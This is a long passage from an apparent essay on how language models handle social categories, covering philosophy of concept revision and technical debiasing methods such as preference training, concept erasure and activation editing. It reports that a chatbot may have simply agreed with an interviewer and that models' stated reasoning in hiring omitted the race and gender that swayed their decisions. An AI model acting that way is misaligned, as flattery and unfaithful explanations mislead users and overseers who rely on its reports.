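These arguments all depend partly on how people respond to models, which philosophy can't establish. Lena Wang's abstract reports no measurements, and Fellows wrote in 2023 that the results of people's interactions with such tools were still largely unknown. Beyer's evidence about what models can do doesn't show that they change how people see social groups.

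Hacking's work on multiple personality offers some historical evidence about older media. An early patient known as Eve had three personalities. After a film about her, doctors diagnosed many more people, most of whom also had three. After a book and a film about Sybil, who had sixteen, the average number of personalities rose to sixteen. The change was large, but nobody assigned patients at random to see the films, so their effect on patients is hard to isolate. Doctors had also heard of Eve and Sybil, and some of the change may have come from what doctors looked for rather than how patients behaved.

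An experiment on models could separate these influences. Suppose that researchers randomly divide 2,000 people into two equal groups. One group reads ten machine-written stories in which most dentists are women, and the other reads ten in which most are men. Two weeks later, everyone estimates the percentage of dentists who are women. If the average estimates differ by 4 percentage points and individual estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference is

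20 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.9 points.

The 95% interval is then about 2.2 to 5.8 points, so the stories probably had a small effect that lasted at least two weeks.

A change in readers' estimates wouldn't show that they respect women more or less, so the researchers would also need to measure behaviour, such as whom people choose for a job. Reading ten stories is also very different from using a model daily for years. Human-written stories with the same proportions might have the same effect, in which case the cause would be the proportions rather than the model's authorship. To demonstrate a full loop, researchers would also have to show that people's changed behaviour alters the category that later models learn.

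### Questions to ask about a category

An assessor can put these questions to any category, including an accurate one:

- Wronging by belief: does the model's conclusion about a person rest on enough evidence for what is at stake, and did it use the other evidence it had?
- Treatment as an individual: how much does the output change when the person's own record contradicts the pattern for their group?
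- Portrayal: does the output demean a group or leave it out, and would members of that group want the model to identify them?
- Unequal shares: which group bears more of the errors, counted among the people who did nothing to deserve them?
- Unequal standing: where people actually use the model, does the category help to keep one group below another?
- Looping: how might people change if they knew about the category, and can they get a wrong label corrected for good?

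## Deciding whether to keep, revise or drop a category, and who may decide

An assessor may conclude that a model's category is inaccurate or wrongs people and still not know what the model should use instead. A developer who stops a model from calling nearly every nurse "she" has to choose what it writes instead, and each alternative has drawbacks. It also isn't obvious who is entitled to make this choice on behalf of everyone who uses the model.

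### Four options

The simplest option is to keep the category and have the model mirror the world. In 2018, women ran 5% of the companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms. An image search for "CEO" that matched this figure would have been discouraging, but people could have used it as evidence of the disparity. Google instead changed its results to show more women. Deery and Bailey (2022) point out in *The Bias Dilemma* that such a change can hide useful information, though they don't call Google's change a mistake.

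A developer might instead mirror ordinary language. Deery and Bailey cite the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, who thinks that reflecting language as people use it is at least as valid an aim as reflecting the world as developers think it should be. Mirroring language can conflict with mirroring the world as it is. Women were rarer in OLMo's training text than in the workforce, so a model can't match both.

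Another option is to revise the category so that it serves a purpose better. For example, Antony (2024) recounts in *Politics, Words, and Concepts* that every American state once defined or understood rape in a way that made it legally impossible for a man to rape his wife. Lawmakers gradually removed this exception. The old definition matched the usage of its time, but that was no reason to keep it.

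A developer could also stop classifying people in a given way. The best-known case for doing so is in Kate Crawford's book *Atlas of AI*, which criticises projects such as ImageNet. Nahum Brown (2025), in *Ethics and AI Classification*, finds five arguments in the book and separates them by whether better categories could solve the problem. Three leave room for a remedy, such as replacing biased labels or first dealing with the injustices that produced them. The other two leave none, since they hold that drawing up a list of categories is always an exercise of power over the people it classifies, and that such a list forces varied cultural material into a single scheme that only seems objective. Brown thinks Crawford defends the argument from power most emphatically but never settles whether the problem can be solved.

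Crawford's case is strongest for labels that nobody needs, such as judgements of character from photographs. It is weaker for labels that people use to detect unfairness, since nobody could have calculated the 5% without counting men and women. Removing a label also doesn't stop a model from learning the grouping from other data. Brown adds that AI makes an old problem worse by hiding who chose the categories and making the results look like facts of nature. Developers could reduce that problem by publishing who chose the categories and why.

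The remaining option is to let the use of a category depend on context. Deery and Bailey compare several kinds of software that might process the sentence "A proper wife should be as obedient as a slave." A transcription program must write it down exactly, because people may need to know what a speaker said. A translation program can choose its words but must keep the meaning. A chatbot asked how obedient a wife should be must never give that answer as its own. The same language model may now do all three jobs, so any fixed rule will work badly for some of them. But a model that adapts to context has to recognise which job it is doing, and its mistakes are harder to predict than those of a fixed rule.

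### Haslanger's revised concepts of gender and race

The most influential proposal for revising social categories is what Sally Haslanger called ameliorative analysis. In 2000, she asked what legitimate purposes a concept such as "woman" could have and which definition would serve them best. Philosophers had usually proposed a definition and checked it against people's intuitions. Haslanger's purpose was to understand oppression and help end it.

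In her first version of the definition, a person is a woman if she is systematically subordinated in some respect, for example economically or legally, and is marked out for this treatment by bodily features, real or imagined, that people take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction. The definition of a man replaces subordination with privilege and "female" with "male". Races are groups that people treat as subordinate or privileged because of features they associate with ancestry from a particular region.

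Under this definition, a society without sexism would have no women, although it might contain exactly the same people. Haslanger accepts this and regards such a society as the goal. The definition also allows for great differences between women's lives, because it requires only that they occupy a similar social position.

Such a definition might be useful for studying discrimination, because it is close to the perceived gender that Yang and colleagues recorded for ImageNet. It would be a poor definition for deciding how a chatbot should address someone.

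### Objections to revising a category

One objection is that a revised definition changes the subject. Antony argues that nobody can revise a concept. Someone who intends the concept of a woman to cover different people has to use that concept to think about the change, and in that thought it still refers to the same people as before. They can form an additional concept, but the old one stays as it was. People can still change what words refer to, and Antony thinks changing words, laws and beliefs is enough for political purposes.

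Haslanger is open about using old words in a new way, and people have accepted such changes before, as with "planet". Whether the old concept survives matters little for a model, because developers can retrain it so that its label covers different people. But Antony's second argument does apply to models. If "woman" meant someone who is subordinated, "women are subordinated" would be true by definition, like "bachelors are unmarried", and would no longer be a discovery. If a model used Haslanger's definition without disclosing it, its answers would have to be that women are subordinated in every country where there are women, and they would no longer be comparable with official statistics.

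Others object that Haslanger's proposal is politically unwise. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Linguistic innovation for gender terms*, discuss Mari Mikkola's argument that most people think unfair norms affect women, not that they make someone a woman. Many women also enjoy being women and take pride in it, so they might gladly help to abolish the norms but refuse to help abolish women, even in Haslanger's technical sense.

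Simion and Kelp add that a new definition might not affect how people think. Someone can recognise drakes reliably without knowing that a drake is a male duck. Similarly, people might agree to a new definition of "woman" and then keep using the old concept. Simion and Kelp would rather leave the concept alone and replace the word with a new one that lacks its political connotations. A new word might not stay free of those connotations for long if people's attitudes didn't change.

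Katharine Jenkins points out that Haslanger's definition also excludes some trans women, because nobody perceives or imagines them to have the relevant bodily features. Jenkins proposes two concepts of equal standing. One is Haslanger's, and the other is based on gender identity, roughly an internal "map" that guides someone through life as a woman. Simion and Kelp reply that each concept can serve its purpose only if the word "woman" expresses it. The first is meant to remind people of subordination, and the second to recognise trans women.

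This problem is less serious for a model, because software can store how people describe their own gender separately from how others perceive it. The word "woman" would still need a meaning in ordinary conversation, but it wouldn't have to serve both purposes.

The last objection is that Haslanger's definition keeps the noun "woman". A noun suggests a kind of person, with further traits that all members share, which is why the conservative writer William F. Buckley could describe George W. Bush as conservative, but not a conservative. Ritchie argues in *Essentializing Language and the Prospects for Ameliorative Projects* that nouns encourage such inferences however they are defined. Haslanger wanted to avoid the idea that all women share an essence, an underlying nature that explains what they are like, but people who adopted her definition would probably go on assuming that they do.

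Replacing nouns with adjectives does not always help. Some autistic people prefer "an autistic" or "autistic person" to "person with autism", because they regard autism as part of who they are. Reformers once replaced "moron" and "idiot" with "mentally retarded person", which became an insult too. Anti-discrimination laws also have to refer to groups.

Ritchie answers that some nouns do little harm. Calling someone a doctor also suggests shared traits, but people know that doctors have a social role and mostly chose it. Reformers should therefore try to present a category as less biological, more obviously social, and more within people's control. These are only rough guides. "Felon" is plainly a legal category but still carries a stigma, and people who believe that homosexuality is inborn tend to be less prejudiced against gay people. Haslanger's definition presents the category as less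 biological and more obviously social, but not as more within people's control, since nobody chooses to be subordinated.

An assessor can use a matched-pair audit to check whether a model reacts to nouns in this way. The assessor could describe the same applicant as "female" in one version and "a female" in the other, then compare how many further traits the model attributes to her. Because "a female" can also sound insulting, the test should include neutral pairs such as "Mexican" and "a Mexican".

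### Testing a definition with a language model

A developer who writes a new definition into a model's instructions can't assume that the model will follow it. Allen's *Conceptual engineering using large language models* tested how GPT-4 applied three definitions of "woman" in October 2023. The definitions came from the Oxford English Dictionary, Haslanger, and Homosaurus, a vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms that defines women mainly by how they identify. The test used 100 people from Wikidata, a public database that listed 50 of them as female or as trans women and the other 50 as male, nonbinary or trans men.

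For each person, GPT-4 received a definition of "woman" and a short summary from Wikipedia. It had to argue, using only the definition, that the person was a woman, and then answer "positive" or "negative". If it lacked the information to be sure, it had to answer "negative". Its answers differed from Wikidata's labels for four people with the dictionary's definition, three with Haslanger's and two with Homosaurus's. Allen attributes five of these nine disagreements to Wikidata and four to GPT-4.

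Allen concludes that the method works well, but the close agreement is suspicious because a Wikipedia summary rarely mentions whether someone is subordinated. If GPT-4 had strictly followed Haslanger's definition and its instructions, it should have rejected most of the 50 women, but it accepted 48. It probably relied on names and pronouns instead. One of the two it rejected was a former governor of an Austrian state, partly because the summary gave no evidence that she was subordinated. Allen counts this as an error, and GPT-4 did misread one clause of the definition, but this may be one of the few cases in which its answer was based on the definition as written.

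Agreement with existing labels is also the wrong measure for a definition meant to change those labels. A better test would use people whom the definitions classify differently, described in enough detail to apply each definition. The tester could also replace "woman" with an invented word. If GPT-4's answers then changed a lot, it had been relying on the ordinary meaning of "woman".

The method is more useful for finding borderline cases. When Allen tested definitions of "planet", most of the disagreements were about objects beyond Neptune, the kind of object that led astronomers to redefine the word. The written arguments also help a person see whether a disagreement came from the definition, the description or the model.

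### The bias dilemma

Deery and Bailey think that developers face a dilemma even when they know which category a model is using. They distinguish descriptive accuracy (matching the facts or people's actual use of language) from normative correctness (matching how things ought to be). People expect a camera to be accurate. If it blurred out everything immoral, the police could not use its pictures to identify a robber. But people expect each other to behave well, and they don't excuse a sexist remark just because many others make it too.

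A language model is partly like each. If developers remove a bias, they may also remove information, including some that could help someone fight injustice. If they keep it, the model may spread it. The model reaches far more people than the original writers did, and later models may learn from its output.

The dilemma arises only if the output is objectionable because it is accurate. The image models that labelled most hairdressers as men were wrong, so correcting them would sacrifice nothing. Deery and Bailey doubt that their dilemma applies even to Google's pictures of chief executives, because other factors already distort search results. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues raise a similar doubt about language models, because marginalised people write less of the text that models learn from. A model may therefore accurately describe how some people use language, but not how everyone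 does.

A model can also make mistakes because it accurately reflects how people use language. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she". Deery and Bailey used Google Translate to translate "Did you meet John's brother? He is a nurse" into Turkish and back into English. The second sentence came back as "She is a nurse." This may reflect how people usually write about nurses, but the translation is wrong.

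Deery and Bailey recommend correcting a model's outputs rather than the model itself, much as orchestras hold auditions behind a screen without first removing the judges' prejudice. One reason is that removing a bias from a model is difficult. Another is that many applications may share the same model, and a researcher studying sexism needs different results than a child using a chatbot does.

Sometimes a developer can also avoid the choice. Google Translate has offered both "he" and "she" translations of a single Turkish sentence about a doctor since 2018, which loses no information and favours neither. An image search could similarly show a varied set of chief executives and state that 5% of actual chief executives are women. The developer must still choose when a model can give only one answer and cannot include an explanation.

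### Negotiating identity in context

*From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (Dunivin, Han and Bollenbocher, 2026) objects to the usual practice of treating identity mainly as something to remove from a model's output. For example, a model that helps assess a child for autism may need to consider gender, because gender affects how children express distress and how adults interpret it. A model that ignores gender may overlook the same children that specialists have long overlooked.

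They propose that models negotiate identity instead. A model would consider which identities might matter, explain which ones it is relying on, ask about anything it needs to know, express its uncertainty, and invite the user to correct it. This makes the context option more specific by describing what a model should do when it can't tell whether a category is relevant.

Negotiation requires a model to have learned something about how groups differ. To show that GPT-4o has learned this, Dunivin and colleagues used it to predict the gender of people who had written angry one-star reviews of doctors. They left out reviews that mentioned family roles or contained words such as "wife", and inferred the writers' actual gender from their first names. One prompt listed a direct statement of gender and a medical condition as possible evidence. The other added emotional expression and writing style,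 and included an instruction to consider gender differences in emotion.

| Answers | Reviews by women and men | Women's reviews labelled "woman" | Men's reviews labelled "woman" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 100 and 100 | 96% | 90% | 0.53 |
| Prompt with emotion and style | 200 and 200 | 86% | 62% | 0.62 |
| Those citing emotion or style | 43 and 36 | 81% | 42% | 0.70 |

With the first prompt, GPT-4o labelled almost everyone a woman and did little better than chance. Mentioning emotion raised its accuracy by about 9 percentage points (95% interval roughly 1 to 17). It was most accurate when it cited emotion or style, but those 79 reviews may have contained the clearest clues. For example, GPT-4o mentioned exclamation marks for ten women and one man, and a direct tone for thirteen men and four women.

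The result shows that a stereotype can contain some real information, but not that a model should use it. Even in the most accurate group, GPT-4o misclassified 42% of the men as women, and a chatbot that needs to know someone's gender can usually ask. Dunivin and colleagues describe this knowledge as a precondition for negotiation, not an example of it.

They also interviewed five chatbots in November 2024. Claude 3 Opus first said that it should not focus on people's social groups at all. When the interviewer suggested that gender might matter in teaching mathematics, it agreed that knowing about the barriers girls face could make it a better tutor. DeepSeek's model suggested asking users whether they avoid any ingredients for religious, ethical or allergy reasons before giving them a recipe. This is a good example of negotiation because the model gets the relevant information without guessing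 the user's religion.

At other times the chatbots avoided difficult choices, applied their principles inconsistently, or talked about fairness in general terms. The interviews are also weak evidence of how the chatbots behave. Claude may have been agreeing with the interviewer, and Kazemi and colleagues found that models' direct answers about gender differed considerably from the scripts they wrote. To test negotiation, an assessor would have to give models real tasks and check whether they ask about identity when it matters and not otherwise.

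### What a model should do about nurses

The options lead to different results for the same category. About 85% of American nurses were women in 2017. The table shows what a model might do with three requests about nurses.

| Option | Asked for a statistic | Asked for a story | Asked whom to hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror the workforce | Gives 85%, with the place and year | Makes about 85 of every 100 nurses women | Prefers applicants who resemble most nurses |
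| Revise towards equal numbers | Gives 50%, which is false | Makes about half of the nurses women | Recommends equal numbers of men and women |
| Stop classifying by gender | Declines to answer | Leaves the nurse's gender out | Ignores gender |

Letting the use of a category depend on context means making a separate choice for each column. The choice is easiest for the statistic, because the user has asked a factual question and only the first answer is both true and useful. If the user then asks why so few nurses are men, the model should discuss the causes and not present the figure as a fact about men's nature.

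Developers have more freedom over the gender of nurses in stories. Matching the workforce is defensible for a realistic story set in an American hospital, but it is harder than it seems because a model that always picks the most likely gender will make every nurse a woman, instead of 85% of them. Equal numbers of men and women would suit a publisher who wants children to see that men can be nurses. Leaving gender out works in a short text but becomes awkward in a novel. None of these choices is false, so a developer can reasonably have the model follow the user's wishes and vary the nurses' gender when the user has no preference.

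Hiring is different because the decision affects a real applicant. The 85% figure shows who became nurses in the past and contains almost no information about whether this applicant would be a good nurse. Hiring equal numbers of men and women would be unfair too. Suppose 85 women and 15 men apply for 20 jobs and are equally qualified on average. Hiring ten of each would give men a 67% chance of a job and women a 12% chance. If the model ignored gender, each applicant would have a 20% chance, and the hospital would hire about 17 women and three men.

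The hospital should still keep a record of applicants' gender, separate from the model's inputs, so that an auditor can check the results. There may be exceptions. If a patient asks for a male nurse to help with washing, gender is relevant to that assignment, though not to the decision to hire the nurse. A male nurse who asks a chatbot how to deal with being the only man on his ward has made his gender relevant to the answer.

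### Who has the authority to revise a category

A developer may have no right to impose even a good revision. In *The New Philosopher-Kings*, Smyth argues that philosophers who want to improve concepts mostly ask about a new concept's effects, and forget to ask who gave them authority over the people who use the old one. Many people understand their own lives partly through concepts such as "gay" or "Japanese". Smyth thinks that people have a right against anyone revising their concepts without the proper authority, and that this right is stronger for concepts that shape their identity.

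To have that authority, a reviser must at least be able to show that most reflective, well-informed users of the concept have strong reasons to endorse the change. These users don't have to agree to it, and nobody has a veto. Smyth's example of a legitimate revision is the extension of marriage to same-sex couples. In the mid-1990s, nearly half of the Americans who opposed it reported disgust towards gay people, and about as many wrongly believed that people choose to be gay. Smyth therefore expects that, without bias and false beliefs, most opponents would have had good reasons to accept the change.

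According to Smyth, Haslanger's proposal for race fails this test. The philosophers Chike Jeffers and Kathryn Belle describe being Black as a source of joy, pride and belonging as well as a target of oppression. If being Black just meant being subordinated, the concept would no longer include that joy, pride and belonging. Smyth sees no bias or factual mistake in wanting to keep them. Haslanger has since said that the proposal was mainly meant to provoke discussion.

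The difficulty with Smyth's test is deciding whose objections to discount. Up to about half of those who opposed same-sex marriage may have had other reasons, depending on how much the two groups of opponents overlapped. A developer who is sure of a revision could dismiss almost any critic as biased. The test is more convincing if the developer has to present evidence of the bias and someone else judges it.

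Smyth's argument may apply better to AI developers than to philosophers. The right to a concept is a claim against anyone who can change how a community thinks and speaks. Few philosophers can do that, but a company whose model writes for millions of people might be able to. Smyth's requirement covers only revising or eliminating an existing concept, though, and adding one is much easier to justify. Nobody lost a concept when activists introduced the term "sexual harassment". By the same reasoning, a developer needs less authority to add a nonbinary option to a form than to redefine "woman" in every answer its model gives.

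Developers who leave a model as it is still face the question of who may decide. The share of women in OLMo 3's stories rose during training, although nobody seems to have decided that it should. If only deliberate changes needed authority, developers could change a category as much as they liked without it, as long as they didn't check how training affected the category.

Developers therefore have to make some of these choices, but they don't have to make them alone. Hung, Huang and Chen (2022) argue in *Ameliorating Algorithmic Bias, or Why Explainable AI Needs Feminist Philosophy* that technical experts can't properly detect bias by themselves, because they may lack the ideas needed to interpret what they find. In practice, these ideas become available only when a diverse group takes part. For example, an engineer might discover that a hiring model penalises two-year gaps in employment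 and see nothing wrong with it, but someone who has left work to care for a disabled child would recognise that the rule affects carers.

People in the affected group often disagree, as autistic people do about the term "person with autism", so consulting a few of them doesn't settle what the group wants. Where possible, a model should let individuals decide how it describes them. Users should have little authority beyond that, because some use models to classify other people. An employer using a hiring model, for example, can't fairly decide how it classifies applicants.

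Experts can say how many nurses are women or whether a test is reliable, but that doesn't entitle them to decide what a word should mean for everyone. Smyth points out that nobody elected them to do so. Legislatures have a better claim to that authority. Antony notes that Canada redefined marriage by legislation, and that some legal identity documents now include a nonbinary category. Such laws change what institutions do, even if people's beliefs don't change immediately.

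### The US order on ideological neutrality

Governments can also influence a model's categories through what they buy. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes historical accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

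The order cites as an example an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. It treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that includes the manipulation of racial or sexual representation. In December 2025, the White House's budget office told agencies how to apply the order and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The order covers only federal purchases. A president can change or revoke it without Congress, so a developer selling to an agency needs to check the current contract terms.

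The order and the analysis above agree about the statistic for nurses. A developer who secretly set a model to make half the nurses in its stories men would probably not comply with the order, but might if they told users about the setting or let them choose it. That would be good practice even without the order, because it lets people see who made the decision.

Deciding what counts as neutral is harder. A model could match the workforce, match the training text or leave gender out. These options give different stories, and each depends on a choice about what the model should reflect. The ban on ideological judgements also applies only to those that developers build in intentionally. An unintended shift, like the one in OLMo 3, seems to fall outside it, even if it produces the same stories as a deliberate one would.

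## Changing a category in a trained model and checking the result

Developers who want a hospital's hiring model to ignore gender can change the data it learns from, train the finished model further, give it instructions when they use it, or edit its internal states while it runs. Some of these changes only suppress a category, which means they stop it from affecting outputs. Others aim to remove it from the internal states as well. Suppression is often enough, but a suppressed category may affect decisions again when the input changes.

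### Changing the training data

The simplest change to the training data is to add a copy of each sentence with "he" and "she" swapped, so that nurses are "he" as often as "she". Rudolph and colleagues note that this is fairly restrictive, because it suits gender and languages like English, where pronouns carry most of the information about gender. Race and class have no such simple swap. Swapping also creates falsehoods, such as medical texts in which women get prostate cancer, so someone has to list the exceptions. The developer then has to repeat at least part of the training, which is expensive.

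It takes fewer resources to write new examples without stereotypes and train the finished model on them. *Acmite* (Lan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method, SynDebias, on three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models' general abilities hardly changed, but all three became slightly more likely to choose a stereotypical sentence over its alternative.

### Training on preferences

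Developers can also train a model on pairs of answers, one biased and one not, to make the unbiased answer more probable. Lan and colleagues compared two methods of this kind, BiasDPO and GenderAlign, with several others, including their own, Acmite. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B in percent. The first column of figures shows how often the model gave the more stereotypical of two sentences the higher probability, where 50 is ideal. The next two columns come from questions about short texts, some of which don't give enough information to answer, so that "unknown" is correct. The last column is an average over tests of science, arithmetic and everyday physical reasoning.

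| Method | Prefers the stereotype | Correct when the answer is open | Correct when the text gives the answer | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 63.4 | 75.0 | 81.2 | 75.5 |
| Synthetic examples (SynDebias) | 64.7 | 72.8 | 81.8 | 75.6 |
| Preference pairs (BiasDPO) | 62.8 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 67.5 |
| Preference pairs (GenderAlign) | 61.6 | 35.2 | 39.3 | 67.9 |
| Editing parameters (BiasEdit) | 61.3 | 76.4 | 82.3 | 67.2 |
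| Steering (DSO) | 63.4 | 73.5 | 81.1 | 75.6 |
| Acmite | 59.4 | 77.0 | 82.6 | 74.3 |

Both kinds of preference training weakened the stereotypes only a little and lowered the model's general ability by about eight points. Lan and colleagues may have tuned their own method more carefully than the others, and preference training doesn't always reduce general ability this much. BiasDPO slightly raised the general ability of another model, Phi-4-mini. But that model's accuracy rose from 92.4% to 95.7% on open questions and fell from 89.4% to 86.9% on questions with a stated answer. This looks like overcorrection, because a model that answers "unknown" too readily would show the same pattern.

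Acmite trains on stereotypes as general ideas instead of on individual biased sentences. Lan and colleagues had a language model extract 3,953 stereotypes from two existing collections and write a fair counterpart for each. The counterpart of "women lack technical competence", for example, describes technical competence as a matter of individual skill. During training, the model processes the same task with the stereotype in its prompt, with the fair counterpart, and with neither. The quantity that training reduces is

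L = L_anchor + λ₁ D(p_s ‖ p_0) + λ₂ D(p_s ‖ p_f).

p_s, p_f and p_0 are the model's probabilities for the next word in those three cases, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of each comparison, and L_anchor keeps the model close to its own neutral answers. The model therefore learns to answer as if the stereotype were absent or replaced by the fair version. Training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and the software switches the adapter on only when an input is similar enough to a stored stereotype.

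This switch preserves the model's general ability. Phi-4-mini scored 68.1% with the adapter always on, compared with 73.2% when the software used it selectively and 73.1% for the original model. Selective use also reduced the model's preference for stereotypical sentences from 59.1% to 55.6%. Lan and colleagues report an average improvement of 22.9% over eight measures of bias and accuracy, but this average overstates the method's effect because small changes in a score can count as large percentage improvements. One bias score moved from −1.59 to −0.46 on a scale from −100 to 100, which counts as an improvement of 71%.

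Acmite is a suppression method because it leaves the original model unchanged. The adapter might also stay off when it is needed in hiring, because an ordinary résumé doesn't resemble a statement about women's technical competence. A matched-pair audit would show whether this happens. The study covers only gender, with two categories.

### Preferences of the reward models

Preference training often relies on a reward model, the second model that scores the answers. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested whether seven published reward models had social preferences of their own. Elle gave them multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys and converted the score r(a) of each answer a into a share,

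share(a) = e^r(a) / (sum of e^r over all the answers),

then compared these shares with the answers of 60 groups of people. How closely a model matched people overall depended mainly on the model, but the models ranked the groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67. They agreed best with people from the American South with less formal education. Their rankings of income groups were particularly alike (0.91), while their rankings by citizenship were almost unrelated (0.05).

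This doesn't necessarily mean that the raters favoured these groups' opinions. A reward model with weak preferences gives every answer a similar share, so it will agree most with whichever groups are most divided.

The evidence about stereotypes is more direct. One of the seven, UltraRM, did well on questions like those in the table, but when choosing a continuation to a sentence about someone, it preferred stereotypical sentences for every group. Some of the others barely distinguished stereotypes from nonsense. When Elle told the models to answer as a member of a particular group, their agreement with that group hardly changed. Most of these data date from 2024. Elle did not train any chatbots with these reward models, so the effect on a finished chatbot is unknown. Still, a developer should test a reward model before using it, because it may reward the stereotype that the training is meant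 to weaken.

### Instructions at use

The easiest intervention is to tell the model not to discriminate, which requires no access to its parameters and works well in simple tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés under names that suggested different races and genders, along with one of four instructions against bias. When the prompt contained little else, the models recommended Black and white applicants for interview at nearly the same rate.

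The gap returned when the prompt included details a real employer might add. With Meta's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. For GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 6 to 9 points. Asking for reasoning before the decision removed the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Race and gender never appeared in the reasoning, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender.

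All these gaps favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. The models' later training or the instructions themselves may have overcorrected, but Karvonen and Marks didn't establish the cause. They suspected the language about diversity on Meta's page, but the gaps were of similar size after they removed it. Nguyen and Tan's small Gemma model had favoured white applicants, so an assessor can't assume which group a model will favour.

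### Projecting out a gender direction

The best-known early edit to a model's numbers comes from Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* Working with word embeddings, they used ten pairs such as "she" and "he" to calculate a gender direction g of length 1. They then replaced the embedding w of every word that should be neutral with

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖.

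The numerator subtracts the part of w that lies along g, and the denominator restores the vector's length to 1. The vector for "nurse" then points towards neither "he" nor "she" along g. A further step made each neutral word equally close to both words in pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather".

People judged 19% of the top 150 analogies from the embeddings to be stereotypical before the edit and 6% after it. For example, the embeddings had completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", but now completed it with "physician". Scores on standard tests hardly changed. But treating paired words alike can remove useful distinctions, such as the fact that "grandfather", unlike "grandmother", can also mean to exempt existing cases from a regulation.

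Three years later, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that much of the grouping remained. They took the 500 words that had leaned most strongly male and the 500 most strongly female, and had a program sort their edited embeddings into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' former leanings 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A classifier trained on 1,000 such words predicted the former leanings of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". The edit had changed each word's relation to the gender direction but left most of the words' relations to each other intact.

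### Current methods of erasure

Later methods of concept erasure, the removal of a category from internal states, repeat the projection or choose it more carefully. Some guarantee that no linear classifier, which only adds up weighted numbers, can recover the category from what remains. A more flexible classifier may still recover it. Suppose that the internal states for women are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for men are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), all equally common. Both groups average (0, 0), so there is no difference in means to project out. But a classifier that multiplies the two numbers gets 1 for every woman and −1 for every man.

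*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) found that even after the best earlier methods it tested, gender or race could still be guessed with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Its own method changes the states step by step until flexible classifiers do little better than chance. This usually makes the states less useful for other predictions, though the loss was smaller in more capable models. The loss was larger when the data were skewed, for example when 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones were not. Race and mood are then hard to separate, so removing one damages the other.

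Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced this cost. They train one network, e, to compress an internal state x and another, d, to reconstruct x from the compressed version and the person's category c. Training minimises

average of ‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ · H(e(x), c),

where H is a measure of dependence that is zero only if the compressed version reveals nothing about c. Since the second network receives the gender separately, the first has no need to keep it. On biographies processed by BERT, an older language model, new classifiers could guess gender only about 56% of the time, which is close to chance, but still identified the right one of 28 professions about 74% of the time. Obliviator managed 56 to 61% at the same level of erasure.

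Simai and colleagues prove that the erasure is complete if reconstruction is perfect and the compressed states are independent of the category. They also assume that everything else about a person is unrelated to the category, but gender and profession are related. They warn that too little erasure can give "a false sense of protection". In the biography tests, the states go to a separate classifier, so the results don't show how a chatbot would write after such an edit.

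### Editing a hiring model as it runs

Karvonen and Marks used a simpler edit to correct the gaps that instructions had failed to prevent. They calculated directions for race and gender from invented scenarios, much as in the steering experiments on mortgages, and adjusted each one for how much the individual numbers in the states normally vary. For each direction u of length 1, they changed every internal state v to

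v′ = v − (v · u − b) u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If the average is 4 for white names and 2 for Black names, the edit sets everyone to 3. Deleting the direction would set everyone to 0, a value that may be typical of neither group. In early trials, deletion left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

The edit reduced the gaps in interview rates in the four open models from as much as 11 points to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all cases. In settings without a gap, the share of applicants the models accepted changed by at most 1.8%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 79.9% to 79.8% for Mistral Small 24B, from 75.7% to 75.2% for Gemma 2 27B, and from 77.3% to 76.2% for Gemma 3 27B. Gemma 3 12B's score fell more, from 73.2% to 69.5%.

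This is good evidence for suppression in hiring, and stronger than the evidence for instructions. Karvonen and Marks did not try to remove the models' knowledge of race and gender, and a flexible classifier might well recover both from the edited states. The study covered only Black and white applicants and only men and women, and most of its prompts had no detailed job description. An employer that rents a model through a website usually can't make this kind of edit.

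### Whether concepts can change before the world does

Rudolph and colleagues want debiasing to change people as well as models. For example, the legal definition of rape now covers rape by husbands, but people's prototype of a rapist may still be a stranger in a dark alley. They think that text from models could shift such prototypes, as films and other media can, and on a much larger scale than reformers who must persuade people one at a time. They base this prediction on research about media, and they stress that changing a model's output does not in itself change anyone's concepts.

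Neufeld (2024), in *Engineering Social Concepts*, sets out a serious objection. According to an influential psychological theory, people's concepts reflect which features they perceive as occurring together in the world. If a campaign persuades people to think of pit bulls as friendly, but they keep meeting and reading about aggressive ones, the old concept will soon return. Stereotypes about social groups would return in the same way, so reformers should change the world first. Bolukbasi and colleagues had considered a similar complaint, that developers should debias society rather than word embeddings. They replied that less biased software might help society a little, and that software should at least not make matters worse.

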